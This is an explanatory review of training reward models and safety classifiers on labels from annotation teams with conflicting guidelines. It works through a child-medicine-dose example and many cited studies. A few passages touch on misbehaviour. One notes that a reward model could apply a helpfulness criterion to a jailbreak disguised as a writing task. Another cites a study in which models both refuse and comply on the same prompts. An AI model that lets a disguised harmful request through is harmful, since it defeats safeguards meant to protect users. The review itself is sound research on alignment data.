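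They then trained reward models on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM, a dataset in which the "annotators" are ten reward models. For models with 3 billion parameters trained on MultiPref, anchors raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, from 73.2% to between 78.4% and 82.1%. Gains were less reliable elsewhere. With 8 billion parameters and HelpSteer2, models scored 88.2% without anchors and 87.6% to 88.8% with them. On PPE-P, a test based on human preferences, one 3-billion-parameter version with anchors trained on MultiPref scored 58.2%, slightly below an ordinary Bradley–Terry model's 59.3%.

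The anchors may also have helped for reasons unrelated to the spread. They came from an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, or from DeepSeek models acting as judges, not from annotation teams. The Skywork model alone scored 93.1% on RewardBench, so its anchors probably passed on some of its general ability and its labelling convention. Fang and colleagues also dropped every pair with tied votes, which removed some of the most contested cases.

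Ranking by a lower quantile also led to better choices when a reward model picked the best of several responses, though quality was measured with another reward model. In reinforcement learning, the assistant trained with anchors kept improving or held steady, while the one trained on bell curves without anchors soon got worse.

The formula for σ fails when two teams each apply their own convention consistently. If Team A always rates F above both thresholds and Team B always rates it below both, q₁ and q₂ are both 60%, so z₁ − z₂ is zero and no finite σ fits. A bell curve puts most opinions near the middle, but here none fall between the thresholds.

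### Spreads with two peaks

A distribution with one peak for each team would describe F better. The categorical version of distributional preference learning could already produce this, and so can the graded reward model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026). *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) borrows a method from image generation. Its network turns random noise into a score over several steps. Repeating this 32 times for the same response gives 32 scores, which can form any number of clusters.

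They compared the clusters with the individual ratings that Zhang and colleagues had released. The model produced separate clusters for 37.6% of responses on which annotators' helpfulness ratings differed by at most one point, 55.5% where they differed by two or more, and 63.2% where some ratings were low and others high. Separate clusters thus became more common as disagreement grew. But ratings differed by at most one point on nearly half of the responses with separate clusters, because only 43% of all responses had ratings that differed by two or more.

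*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) found a related weakness in models trained to predict the variance of ratings. Their predictions rose with real disagreement but clustered around the middle, so they were too low for the most contested items and rarely reached zero for items with full agreement. More reasoning doesn't reliably fix this. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) found that models trained to reason towards checkable answers were worse at predicting disagreement when annotators differed a lot.

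### Text generators that alternate

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, found that a language model fine-tuned on an equal mix of two named behaviours shows each about half the time. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, found a similar result with facts. They trained four language models on biographies of invented people. Half of these people had two versions of their biography, which disagreed about, for example, where the person had studied. The models gave the two versions nearly equal probability. Their predictions narrowed towards one answer from layer to layer and became uncertain again only near the final layers.

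Models trained on an unequal mix of answers favour the more common one. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), small models learned from correct answers mixed with a consistent set of false ones. They gave the false answer a higher probability on 53% of test pairs when the mix was even, 72% when false answers made up 60% of it, and 90% when they made up 80%. These figures don't measure how often a model would write each answer. Always taking the likeliest answer could therefore hide a minority convention that the model still represents.

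Having an assistant alternate between two safety rules works poorly. If it gave the full dose 60% of the time and the cautious answer otherwise, a parent who asked three times would have a 94% chance of getting the dose at least once, so Team B's prohibition would have little effect on anyone willing to ask again.

Reinforcement learning also tends to remove the mixture. With the ordinary scores from the medicine example, 1.55 for C and 1.24 for F, an assistant that gives F 60% of the time and C 40% of the time earns an average of 1.36, but it would earn 1.55 by always giving C. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward naturally causes this kind of collapse, even when the reward is sound. A penalty for moving away from the starting model can preserve some of the mixture.

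Inconsistent behaviour doesn't prove that a model learned two conventions. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) gave models the same prompts repeatedly with different random seeds and found that 12–24% of prompts, depending on the model, drew both refusals and compliance at a common setting for randomness. With randomness set to zero, 5–12% still did, partly because the model that judged the replies was also inconsistent. The study didn't trace any of this inconsistency to conflicting labels.

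### What a wide spread leaves unknown

A wide spread shows that labels conflict, but not which team is responsible. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains model judges to predict the share of annotators who prefer each response, and defines that share as the average of each annotator's probability of choosing it. The 60–40 split between F and C could therefore also come from a single team whose members each choose F 60% of the time.

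When each item has few labels, careless work can look like a difference in convention. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate speech labels from three annotators per post, acknowledges that a two-to-one split may reflect different thresholds for what is hateful or just one annotator misreading the post.

The developer also can't tell from the spread which rule is right, because F has the same mean and spread whichever rule the developer's policy supports. If the policy allows any dose printed on the packet, Team B's labels for F are mistakes, and the developer should correct them. If the policy forbids specific doses for children, Team A's labels are the mistakes.

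## When models infer which team labelled an item

A reward model isn't given the name of the team that labelled an item, but it may be able to infer the team from features of the prompt or response, called source cues. A source cue might be a topic, a spelling, a language or the style of the model that wrote the responses. A reward model that picks up on these cues can apply Team A's rule to text that resembles Team A's items and Team B's rule to text that resembles Team B's, instead of blending the two rules everywhere.

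### How a cue changes the predicted label

The predicted label is each team's label, weighted by the chance that this team labelled an item with this text. For the full answer (F) against the cautious one (C):

P(F beats C | text) = P(Team A | text) × P(F beats C | text, Team A) + P(Team B | text) × P(F beats C | text, Team B)

In the medicine example, Team A always prefers F to C and Team B never does. If nothing in the text points to either team, the prediction is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0, or 60% for F. If a cue makes it 95% likely that Team A labelled the item, the prediction is 95%.

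Suppose Team A mostly labels prompts from American users and Team B mostly labels prompts from British ones. A model could then infer which team labelled a prompt from the name it uses for a medicine, because Americans say "acetaminophen" and the British say "paracetamol" for the same drug.

| The parent writes | Chance that Team A labelled it | Prediction for F over C | Highest-scoring response |
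|---|---|---|---|
| "fever medicine" | 60% | 60% | C |
| "acetaminophen" | 95% | 95% | F |
| "paracetamol" | 5% | 5% | C |

(The last column comes from the Borda count over all three responses, including the refusal, R.) An American parent would get the dose and a British parent would get a referral, although neither guideline names the drug.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also calculate pooled labels by averaging over the hidden context, but their formula uses the same mix of contexts for every item, whereas here the mix depends on the item's text. A model can learn this dependence without any concept of a team, because training matches its predictions to the recorded labels, and prompts with "acetaminophen" come with different labels from prompts with "paracetamol".

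Even a weak cue can change the ranking. F has the highest Borda count whenever the chance that Team A labelled the item is above two-thirds, and without a cue that chance is already 60%. Suppose that 45% of Team A's prompts and 30% of Team B's open with "Hello". A prompt with the greeting has a 69% chance of coming from Team A, and one without it has a 54% chance. With unlimited data, an ideal reward model would rank F first for parents who say hello and C first for those who don't. A real reward model might not pick up such a small difference.

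The usual test of a reward model would not reveal the problem. Developers typically set aside some of the labels and check how well the model predicts them, but those labels come from the same teams and the same kinds of prompt as the training labels. In comparisons of F with C, a model that ignores the drug's name can predict at most 60% of the labels correctly. One that uses the name can reach 95%, so it looks better.

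### Cues and legitimate reasons

Assistants should often answer two prompts differently. For example, if the parent adds that the child has liver disease, Team A's annotators might also prefer a referral. That detail changes what a team's rule recommends, so it is a legitimate reason for a different answer. In the formula, a reason changes a team's own label, P(F beats C | text, Team A), whereas a pure source cue changes only the weight, P(Team A | text).

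Some features of an item both reveal which team labelled it and bear on the correct label. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data, one vendor supplied all the multilingual labels, and its annotators gave milder ratings than the other vendor's did. A model trained on the data could learn to predict weaker preferences for prompts in Korean, for example. That would be reasonable if the Korean responses were closer in quality, but not if the vendor had just trained its staff to avoid strong ratings.

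A developer can test whether a drug's name affects how a team labels a prompt by showing members of that team both the "acetaminophen" and "paracetamol" versions. If they give both the same label, the name isn't a reason under their convention. If their labels differ, the name matters to them, and the developer still has to decide whether it should.

### Prompt types in HH-RLHF

The most direct evidence that reward models use source cues is a short passage in an appendix to Siththaranjan and colleagues' paper. They first trained reward models on HH-RLHF with its original labels. One part of the dataset contains mostly ordinary requests and the other mostly attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so the prompts in the two parts look very different. They found that models trained on both parts could identify the type of prompt and judge responses to harmful prompts by harmlessness and responses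 to harmless prompts by helpfulness.

This is why the researchers relabelled half of the data under the opposite instruction before they ran their jailbreak tests. A developer who pools the original files may get a model that behaves quite differently and compromises less on typical prompts.

The finding is the most relevant result on this question because it concerns real preference labels made under two sets of instructions. But Siththaranjan and colleagues give no figures for it and didn't edit prompts to find out which features the models relied on.

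The prompt type may also have been more than a cue. Most developers would want an assistant to treat a request for help with a bank robbery differently from a request for a recipe. But a reward model could go wrong on prompts whose appearance doesn't match their purpose. It might apply the helpfulness criterion to a jailbreak that presents a harmful request as an ordinary writing task, or the harmlessness criterion to a crime novelist's innocent question. The appendix includes no test of either case.

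### Separating the prompt from the labelling objective

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, measured what happens when the usual link between prompt and instruction no longer holds. They treat the problem as confounding, in which a hidden factor influences both what people see and how they judge it. In one example, medical experts ask about niche topics and also like detailed answers full of jargon. A model trained on their choices may predict that anyone who asks about such a topic wants jargon.

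For the experiment, they used the version of HH-RLHF that includes GPT-3.5's labels. Each example had a prompt type (from the helpfulness part or the harmlessness part) and an objective (the criterion behind the label). A single parameter controlled how closely they matched:

ρ = P(prompt type = objective)

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar built six training sets of 30,000 examples, each split equally between two objectives. The sets differed in ρ, which measures how closely the prompt type matches the labelled objective, with values of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. At ρ = 1, as in the original dataset, every prompt is labelled for the objective it was written for. At ρ = 0.5, the prompt type gives no information about the objective.

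They trained three reward model designs on each set. All three received the objective as an input but not the prompt type, and started from the same numerical representation of the text, taken from the language model Llama-3-8B.

- The *base* model adds the objective to the representation of the text and feeds both through one small network.
- The *multihead* model first converts the text into a shared representation, without using the objective. It then has a separate output network, or head, for each objective.
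- The *adversarial* model adds another network to the multihead design, which tries to predict the objective from the shared representation. Training changes the representation to make this prediction fail, while still rewarding accurate scores. The aim is to discard information about the prompt type that doesn't help to judge the response.

The researchers then tested the models on new examples, some in which the objective matched the prompt type and some in which it didn't. The table shows the percentage of labels each model predicted correctly.

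| ρ in training | Base, matched | Multihead, matched | Adversarial, matched | Base, mismatched | Multihead, mismatched | Adversarial, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.9 | 66.0 | 66.3 | 60.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 |
| 0.6 | 61.3 | 67.0 | 67.3 | 59.6 | 62.4 | 63.0 |
| 0.7 | 62.5 | 67.2 | 67.6 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.3 |
| 0.8 | 63.7 | 67.6 | 67.9 | 56.7 | 58.6 | 61.3 |
| 0.9 | 64.2 | 67.9 | 68.4 | 55.9 | 56.3 | 58.9 |
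| 1.0 | 64.1 | 67.9 | 68.4 | 54.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 |

As the prompt type became a better guide to the objective, all three designs improved on matched examples and got worse on mismatched ones. At ρ = 1, the adversarial model was right 68.4% of the time on matched examples and 53.5% on mismatched ones, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A developer who tested only on matched examples would have missed the decline, because each design's accuracy on those was within 0.1 points of its highest.

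The adversarial design helped only when the training data included some mismatched examples. At ρ = 0.8, the adversarial model beat the base model by 4.6 points on mismatched examples, but at ρ = 1 it did slightly worse. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar explain this through a condition called overlap, which requires each objective to have some chance of occurring with each kind of text. If Team A labelled every "acetaminophen" prompt and Team B every "paracetamol" prompt, the data would not show how Team A would label a "paracetamol" prompt. The data would fit two teams with different rules just as well as one rule in which the drug's name matters, and no training method could determine from the labels alone which explanation was correct.

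A little overlap helped the adversarial design a lot. Lowering ρ from 1 to 0.9, which makes about 3,000 of the 30,000 training examples mismatched, raised its accuracy on mismatched examples by 5.4 points. That is more than half of the 10.2 points it gained when ρ was lowered to 0.5. The base model gained only 1 point from the change to 0.9.

However, humans labelled the matched examples, while GPT-3.5 labelled the mismatched ones and often disagreed with the human annotators even under the same instruction. At ρ = 1, the training data contained no GPT-3.5 labels, so part of the models' poor performance on mismatched examples may reflect unfamiliar labelling habits rather than a wrong criterion. Having the same annotators label both kinds of example would avoid this problem.

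The experiment gave models the objective as an input, so it also doesn't show a model inferring the objective from the text. It does show that stating the objective didn't ensure that models applied it correctly to an unfamiliar type of prompt, which may be more worrying for developers. The accuracy figures can't show the cause. A model might have ignored the stated objective and followed the prompt type, or its harmlessness head might never have learned to judge ordinary requests because it had trained only on provocative ones.

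Another experiment in the paper suggests that an imperfect cue can reduce accuracy, even when the labels don't come from two teams. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar took responses scored for truthfulness and for following instructions, and generated labels from a fixed formula that weighted the two scores one quarter and three quarters. They then varied the correlation between the scores in the training data. On test pairs where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, accuracy fell from 64.5% with no correlation to 59.7% with a correlation of 0.6 and 57.8% with 0.9. The correlation across the whole source dataset was 0.63, so the 59.7% figure is probably the most realistic.

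### How easily text reveals its source

A source cue can affect a reward model only if the text contains one. Several studies show that text often reveals its origin, although none involves preference labels.

*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019), an early study, trained the language model BERT to recognise individually the five most productive annotators in each of three datasets of questions and sentences. BERT's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, with 1 as perfect, was between 0.76 and 0.91 for the top five in CommonsenseQA. It was 0.8 for the most productive annotator in OpenBookQA, who had written 24% of the examples, but below 0.5 for the top five in MNLI, a much larger dataset with 380 annotators.

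When Geva and colleagues added an annotator's ID to each example, the model's accuracy on its main task also improved, from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. The gain on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, could have been due to chance. A model tested on OpenBookQA examples from five annotators absent from its training data scored 12 to 23 points lower than on a random sample of the same size.

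These annotators wrote the examples, so the text contained their vocabulary and habits. An annotator who only picks the better of two responses adds no text, but in many preference projects, including HH-RLHF, annotators also write the prompts. The results of Geva and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained on data from these projects could recognise a prolific annotator, and perhaps a whole team with a shared style. The results don't show that the model would learn a different labelling rule for each annotator or team.

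Differences in how organisations process text can also leave traces. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) studied large collections of web pages used to train language models. Three of them, C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, come from the same web archive and were filtered in similar ways, yet a small classifier identified the right collection for 74.8% of passages, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. When choosing only between C4 and FineWeb, the classifier was right 88% of the time, while two machine-learning researchers who had studied examples averaged 63%. A manual check of the data would therefore miss many cues that a model can find.

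Removing the cues is difficult. With C4 and FineWeb, the researchers had a language model rewrite every passage before they trained and tested a classifier. Accuracy fell from 87.4% to 83.2% when the rewriting kept the original structure, and to 66.0% when it also dropped unnecessary formatting. Just removing line breaks, lists and similar formatting left accuracy at 72.4%. Formatting was an important cue, but the classifier also used vocabulary and subject matter.

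Mansour and Heckel also found that a small classifier could tell apart the responses of most pairs of chatbots they tested, though it could not distinguish DeepSeek-V3 from GPT-4o on one common set of prompts, and a much stronger classifier still got 30% wrong. Such differences between chatbots matter for preference data because annotation teams often judge responses from different models, or from different versions of one model. In HH-RLHF, nearly all the harmlessness labels are for output from the earliest model, so a model trained on the labels could infer the annotators' instruction from the style of a response, even without the prompt.

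Safety data can be just as recognisable. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 datasets of malicious and ordinary prompts and trained a classifier to identify the dataset from a language model's internal representation of each prompt. The classifier was right 96.6% of the time. Some of the datasets were easy to tell apart because they ranged from office emails to jailbreaks, and the study didn't involve teams with conflicting rules. Still, a developer who merges safety datasets from several vendors should assume that a model can tell many of them apart.

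### Learning which sources to rely on

A model may be able to recognise a source without using that knowledge in its predictions. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training can change how much a model uses information from a particular source.

They invented aliases for famous people and wrote short definitions, such as one linking the alias "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two random strings of letters, which served as tags for two sources. The experiment had two stages:

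1. The researchers fine-tuned a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on definitions and on separate questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers. If a definition linked "xyz" to Cleopatra, for example, the answers described xyz as a queen. Definitions with the second tag always contradicted the answers.
2. They continued training on definitions of new aliases with both tags, this time without any questions or answers. Then they asked the model about the new aliases.

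The model's answers followed the new definitions more often when the definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent across 20 runs. Because the tags were random strings, the difference must have come from the first stage of training.

The researchers also weakened the link between tag and reliability. When each tag was right half the time, the tag made no difference, and its effect grew as the link became stronger. When the link held for 95% of the aliases, the tag had more influence than the evidence about an individual alias, so the model relied more on a false definition with the usually reliable tag than on a true one with the usually unreliable tag. A reward model that behaved this way would apply a team's usual rule even to items where the team had made an exception.

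That comparison is speculative. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used artificial data about facts, where one source was right and the other was wrong, whereas two annotation teams can both be right under their own guidelines. The tags were also explicit, more like a label a developer adds on purpose than a cue hidden in ordinary prose. The researchers can't fully explain the effect. When they fine-tuned pretrained models of different sizes from one family, it first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters, although a much smaller model trained from scratch on a simpler task also showed it weakly.

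The researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to identify which tag had introduced an alias. It failed with the standard word order, even though the tags had clearly affected what the model learned. So a developer who finds no sign of team identity in a reward model's activations can't conclude that team identity had no effect on training.

### A cue-swap test

A decisive test would keep the item fixed, change only the cue and measure the change in score. A developer could run this test on the medicine example as follows.

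1. Train a classifier to predict the team from the text, and find features that it relies on, such as the name of the drug.
2. Write two versions of each test prompt that differ only in that feature. Keep the candidate responses identical, and make sure that they don't contain the feature.
3. Ask members of both teams to label both versions, to check that the feature doesn't change what either team's rule recommends.
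4. Score the responses under each version, and compare the gap r(F) − r(C) between them.

The test has to use the gap because training determines only the differences between scores for the same prompt. F could score higher under "acetaminophen" merely because all responses do.

The weighting formula predicts how large the change should be. Let w₁ and w₂ be the chances that Team A labelled the two versions, and let p_A and p_B be the shares of each team's labels that favour F. If the model fully uses the cue, the predicted probability that F beats C changes by

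(w₁ − w₂) × (p_A − p_B)

With the two drug names, w₁ is 0.95 and w₂ is 0.05. If both teams applied their rules perfectly, the probability would change by 90 percentage points. If each team departed from its rule 10% of the time, p_A would be 0.9 and p_B would be 0.1, so the change would be 72 points. If a model ignored the cue, the probability would not change. Most real models would probably fall in between.

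Two comparisons would make the result easier to interpret. First, reward models can react to any change of wording, so the developer should also swap words that are equally common in both teams' prompts. Second, the developer should test C against the refusal, R. Both teams prefer C to R, so p_A − p_B is zero and the formula predicts no change. If the drug name strongly affected this pair too, something other than the conflict between the teams would be responsible.

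A change in the gap could still come from something the language model learned before training on preference labels, such as an association between British spelling and a more cautious style. To rule this out, the developer could train a second reward model on items assigned to the teams at random, so that the drug name no longer predicts the team. If the effect disappears in the second model, the link between cue and team caused it.

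We found no published test of this kind on labels from real vendors, possibly because outsiders rarely have the necessary data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) face the same obstacle in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, which proposes a way to audit whether stressful working conditions affect annotators' preferences. They write that the available preference datasets typically contain prompts, responses and labels, often include timestamps, and only sometimes include annotator IDs, and that detailed records of who received which tasks are often missing. Without this information, a researcher can't work out which features are associated with which team.

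HelpSteer3 is a partial exception because its vendors are known, but its second vendor handled only multilingual prompts, so the obvious cue to swap is the language. Translating a prompt and its responses can change their quality as well as the likely vendor, and there are no English prompts labelled by the second vendor to compare against. A developer that has recorded which team labelled each item and sent the same kinds of prompt to several vendors could run a much cleaner test, mostly by scoring edited prompts with a reward model it already has.

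## Marking each label with its team or its rules

A developer who knows which team gave each label can include the team in the model's input. In the medicine example, the labels split 60–40 between F and C, so a reward model that doesn't receive the team has an average loss of at least 0.67 on that pair. With the team as an input, the loss can fall almost to zero, because every label marked "Team A" favours F and every label marked "Team B" favours C. The model learns both rules, so whoever uses it has to choose which one to apply.

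### One sentence cut two ways

Researchers working on Chinese text met this problem years before chatbots were common. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so many language programs must first divide a sentence into words. Several institutions built large collections of hand-divided text (corpora) to train such programs, but they followed different standards. *Adversarial Multi-Criteria Learning for Chinese Word Segmentation* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2017) uses the sentence "Yao Ming reaches the final" to illustrate the differences.

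| Corpus | Division into words |
|---|---|
| Penn Chinese Treebank | 姚明 (Yao Ming) / 进入 (reaches) / 总决赛 (the final) |
| Peking University (PKU) | 姚 (Yao) / 明 (Ming) / 进入 (reaches) / 总 (overall) / 决赛 (final) |

Chen and colleagues trained one neural network on eight corpora, with a shared layer that processes every sentence and a private layer for each corpus. To divide a sentence by the PKU standard, the simplest version of the network combines the output of the shared layer with that of PKU's private layer. The shared layer can learn whatever the standards have in common. For example, the corpora differ on whether to separate a surname from a given name, but they put a word boundary before the surname and another after the given name.

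Networks trained separately on each corpus had an average F1 score of 94.14 out of 100, and joint training raised it to 94.89. But the score on MSRA, one of the larger corpora, fell slightly, from 95.84 to 95.74. Chen and colleagues suspected that the shared layer had learned patterns specific to the other corpora. They added an adversarial network, like the one in Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's reward model, to train the shared layer to discard information that identified the corpus. The average rose only to 94.98, but the MSRA score rose to 96.04.

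He, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Effective Neural Solution for Multi-Criteria Word Segmentation*, replaced the private layers with a much simpler device, an artificial token at each end of a sentence to name the corpus. The network processed these tokens like ordinary characters. A user who wants the PKU standard adds the PKU tokens to a new sentence. The network should split "Li Le reaches Benz Inc" into three, four or five words, depending on the tokens.

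Training jointly rather than separately on the same eight corpora raised the average F1 score from 95.08 to 95.73, and scores improved on every corpus. He et al. observe that small corpora gained more than large ones. The two biggest gains, of 1.6 and 1.1 points, were for corpora in traditional characters, which may have benefited from joint training with a much larger traditional corpus.

Both papers compare joint training on marked corpora with separate training, but neither reports a network trained on all the corpora without marks. The comparisons therefore show that joint training with marks can improve results despite the corpora's conflicting standards, but not how much worse the results would have been without the marks.

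### Three kinds of mark

The mark can name the team, name the objective behind the label, or contain the full text of the rule.

| Mark | What Team B's labels would carry | What a new team or rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | "Team B" | Labels from the new team |
| Named objective | "Caution" | Labels for the new objective, unless its name is clear enough |
| Text of the rule | "Do not give a specific dose for a child" | Possibly no new labels |

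Marking labels with a named objective lets teams with the same purpose share a mark, so a model can learn from their labels together. But the model may misapply the objective to a type of prompt that never had that mark in training, as in Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiment.

### Annotator identities

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys more than 110 works on annotator disagreement and describes two main ways to represent an annotator's identity. One gives each annotator a separate output network, or head, on top of a shared network. The other gives each annotator an embedding, a list of numbers that the model learns and combines with the text. Embeddings are more practical when thousands of annotators have each labelled only a few items.

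In *You Are What You Annotate*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested two kinds of embedding on eight datasets. The model learned the first kind directly for each annotator. It calculated the second by averaging the embeddings of the labels the annotator had given to other items, so someone who often chose "hateful" would have a different embedding from someone who rarely did. The embeddings added less than 1% to the model's size and improved predictions of individual annotators' labels on six of the eight datasets.

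Adding the annotator's ID to the text made predictions worse on Go Emotions, a dataset of emotion labels from 82 annotators. Six language models predicted 62.9% to 63.6% of the labels correctly from the text alone, 58.6% to 62.3% with the ID in the text, and 65.7% to 70.0% with learned annotator embeddings. Geva and colleagues had found that adding IDs improved predictions, and He and colleagues' tokens also worked well. One possible reason the tokens worked is that He and colleagues' network learned each one from scratch, whereas a language model may split an ID written as ordinary text into fragments that already have other uses.

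Small teams are a problem for any identity mark, because the model has little data from which to learn their conventions. Xu and Jurgens found that the most successful methods use partial pooling, which combines an annotator's own labels with what the model has learned from everyone else. Suppose a new vendor marks 15 of 20 responses as unsafe, while other vendors mark about half as unsafe. Its labels alone give an estimate of 75%. If the model gives the general average as much weight as 20 more labels, the estimate becomes (15 + 10) / 40 = 62.5%. Partial pooling keeps the model from reading too much into a small sample, but it also pulls the estimate for a small team with an unusual rule towards the majority's rule.

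A new team can also reuse what a model has learned from other teams. Chen and colleagues froze the shared layer trained on their eight corpora and trained only the remaining parts on posts from the Chinese social network Weibo. The F1 score was 94.24, compared with 93.94 for a network trained on the posts alone. But the Weibo training set had about 421,000 words, so this isn't good evidence of how well the method would work for a vendor with a few hundred labels.

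Even with plenty of data, a team's identity mark doesn't record the rule the team followed. A developer can't read "no specific doses for children" from Team B's embedding. If Team B starts to allow packet doses, the same mark will cover labels made under both rules until someone creates a new mark. Deng and colleagues tested only annotators who appeared in the training data, so their results don't show what a model would do for a team that wasn't in its training data.

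### Classifiers that take the rule as input

A classifier that receives the text of the rule could, in principle, apply a new rule without new labels. Researchers at the Chinese technology company Ant Group built such a safety classifier, which they describe in *SingGuard* (2026). It handles both text and images, and they define its task as

f(x, P) → (y, z, c)

where x is the content, P is the list of rules in force, y is "safe" or "unsafe", z is optional reasoning and c is the rule that the content breaks, if any. Given response F, the classifier should output "safe" when P contains Team A's rule and "unsafe" when P contains Team B's.

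Adding rules to the prompt isn't enough to achieve this, because a classifier can learn that certain content is always unsafe and ignore the rules. The researchers therefore built training examples in which the same content appears with different rules:

1. They vary the rules shown with an item, from the whole rulebook to a single relevant or irrelevant rule, and also vary the wording.
2. They edit a rule, for example by adding an exemption or widening its scope, and relabel the item under the edited rule. An unsafe item may become safe, or a safe one unsafe.
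3. A language model writes new rules from outside the rulebook, and other models check that each one is general and applies to the item as intended.

This creates the overlap missing from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's hardest case. Similar content appears under several rules, so the classifier can no longer predict the label from the content alone.

The researchers tested the result on 2,000 examples, divided equally among four cases. In the table, "safe to unsafe" means an item is safe under the default rules but breaks a rule in force for the test. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

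| Model | Unsafe to unsafe | Safe to safe | Unsafe to safe | Safe to unsafe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model | 52.4 | 94.4 | 73.8 | 38.0 | 64.7 |
| Qwen3-32B-Thinking, a larger general model | 64.8 | 93.2 | 73.6 | 51.8 | 70.9 |
| SingGuard, with reasoning | 75.8 | 91.6 | 72.2 | 57.0 | 74.2 |

SingGuard caught 66.4% of violations, compared with 45.2% for Qwen3-VL-8B, but it also wrongly flagged 18.1% of permitted content, compared with 15.9%. It was no better than Qwen3-VL-8B at recognising that a rule had been relaxed, and it missed 43% of violations of newly added rules. A larger general model without the special training came within about three points of SingGuard's average score. On these results, SingGuard is still some way from switching reliably between two vendors' guidelines.

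Performance on a real vendor's rules could be lower still. Language models wrote the new test rules in much the same way as the training rules, so the test rules were probably clearer and more uniform than guidelines from several companies. *SingGuard* also warns that ambiguous, incomplete or conflicting rules can still lead to inconsistent judgments.

### Keeping each dataset's own categories

The gaming platform Roblox built Roblox Guard 1.0, a text-only classifier with a similar aim. In *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) describe fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 384,000 examples from three public safety datasets and a set generated by language models. Each example kept its original dataset's categories and labels, and the classifier received the relevant categories (the taxonomy)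 along with the text. The researchers also varied the order in which the classifier gave its label, category and reasoning, so that it wouldn't depend on one format.

Nandwana and colleagues say the classifier generalises to taxonomies it hasn't seen, but its results on outside datasets were mixed. Of seven models, it had the best F1 score on ToxicChat (79.1%), a set of real user prompts, and the worst on OpenAI's moderation dataset (70.3%). On Roblox's own benchmark, whose categories include asking for donations and directing users to other platforms, it scored 79.6%, compared with 66.3% for GPT-4o.

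The score on Roblox's benchmark is weak evidence of how the classifier handles unseen rules, though, because a language model had generated many of the training examples from Roblox's own policy. When the researchers trained a version without any generated examples, its score there fell to 20.3%. Part of the fall may have other causes, since removing those examples also removed 45% of the training data, and the resulting version failed to produce valid answers on another benchmark. Even so, 20.3% is a better indication than 79.6% of how this classifier would handle a detailed rulebook that was absent from its training data.

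In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) also keep each source's taxonomy. They used content from four public safety datasets to build a dataset for training probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. They paired each item once with a category it violates and once with a category it doesn't, both from the item's own source. For example, a reply that helps someone hack into an ex-partner's account is paired with "Cybercrime" (a violation) and with "Physical Harm" (not a violation). The content is identical in both examples, so a probe that only detects harmful content can't tell them apart.

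The resulting dataset has 1,535,252 examples and includes several wordings of each category. Where individual annotators' votes were available, Wu and Wei left out categories that only a minority had chosen. They never apply one source's categories to another source's content, so they don't have to decide whether BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF mean the same thing by "violence". But the dataset therefore contains no direct conflicts between sources. A probe trained on it would learn to match content to categories, but nobody could use the dataset to check whether the probe gives response F opposite labels under Team A's and Team B's rules.

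Another weakness of marking labels with a written rule is that the team may not follow it. Most of Cisco's annotators didn't flag requests for pirated films, although their guideline listed piracy as a crime. If a developer marked those labels with the guideline, a model would learn to read "piracy is a violation" as permitting piracy. Marking them with the team's identity would at least be accurate, since that doesn't specify a rule.

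### Explaining away an unwanted convention

A developer may want to use a team's data without adopting one of its conventions. Inoculation prompting, which two research groups described in October 2025, adds an instruction requesting the unwanted behaviour to the training examples. The developer leaves the instruction out when the model is in use, and the behaviour then appears much less often.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment that most resembles combining labels from two teams. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions, half in Spanish and half in French. On unrelated prompts, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. They then trained another model, adding the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" only to the Spanish half. When prompted without the instruction, this model reliably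 answered in French. When they marked the French half instead, the model answered in Spanish.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish answers less surprising to the model. Training changes a model less when its predictions are closer to the target, so if the instruction already makes a Spanish answer likely, training on that answer does less to make the model use Spanish in general.

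A developer who preferred Team A's rule could try the same thing in the medicine example. During fine-tuning, the developer would pair only Team B's cautious responses with an instruction such as "Never state a specific dose for a child". After fine-tuning, the assistant should be more likely to give the dose when the instruction is absent. The label "Team B" alone might not work. In another of Tan and colleagues' experiments, an instruction that relied on an invented fact worked only after the model had learned that fact. A model would probably have to know what Team B does before the team's name could explain the cautious responses.

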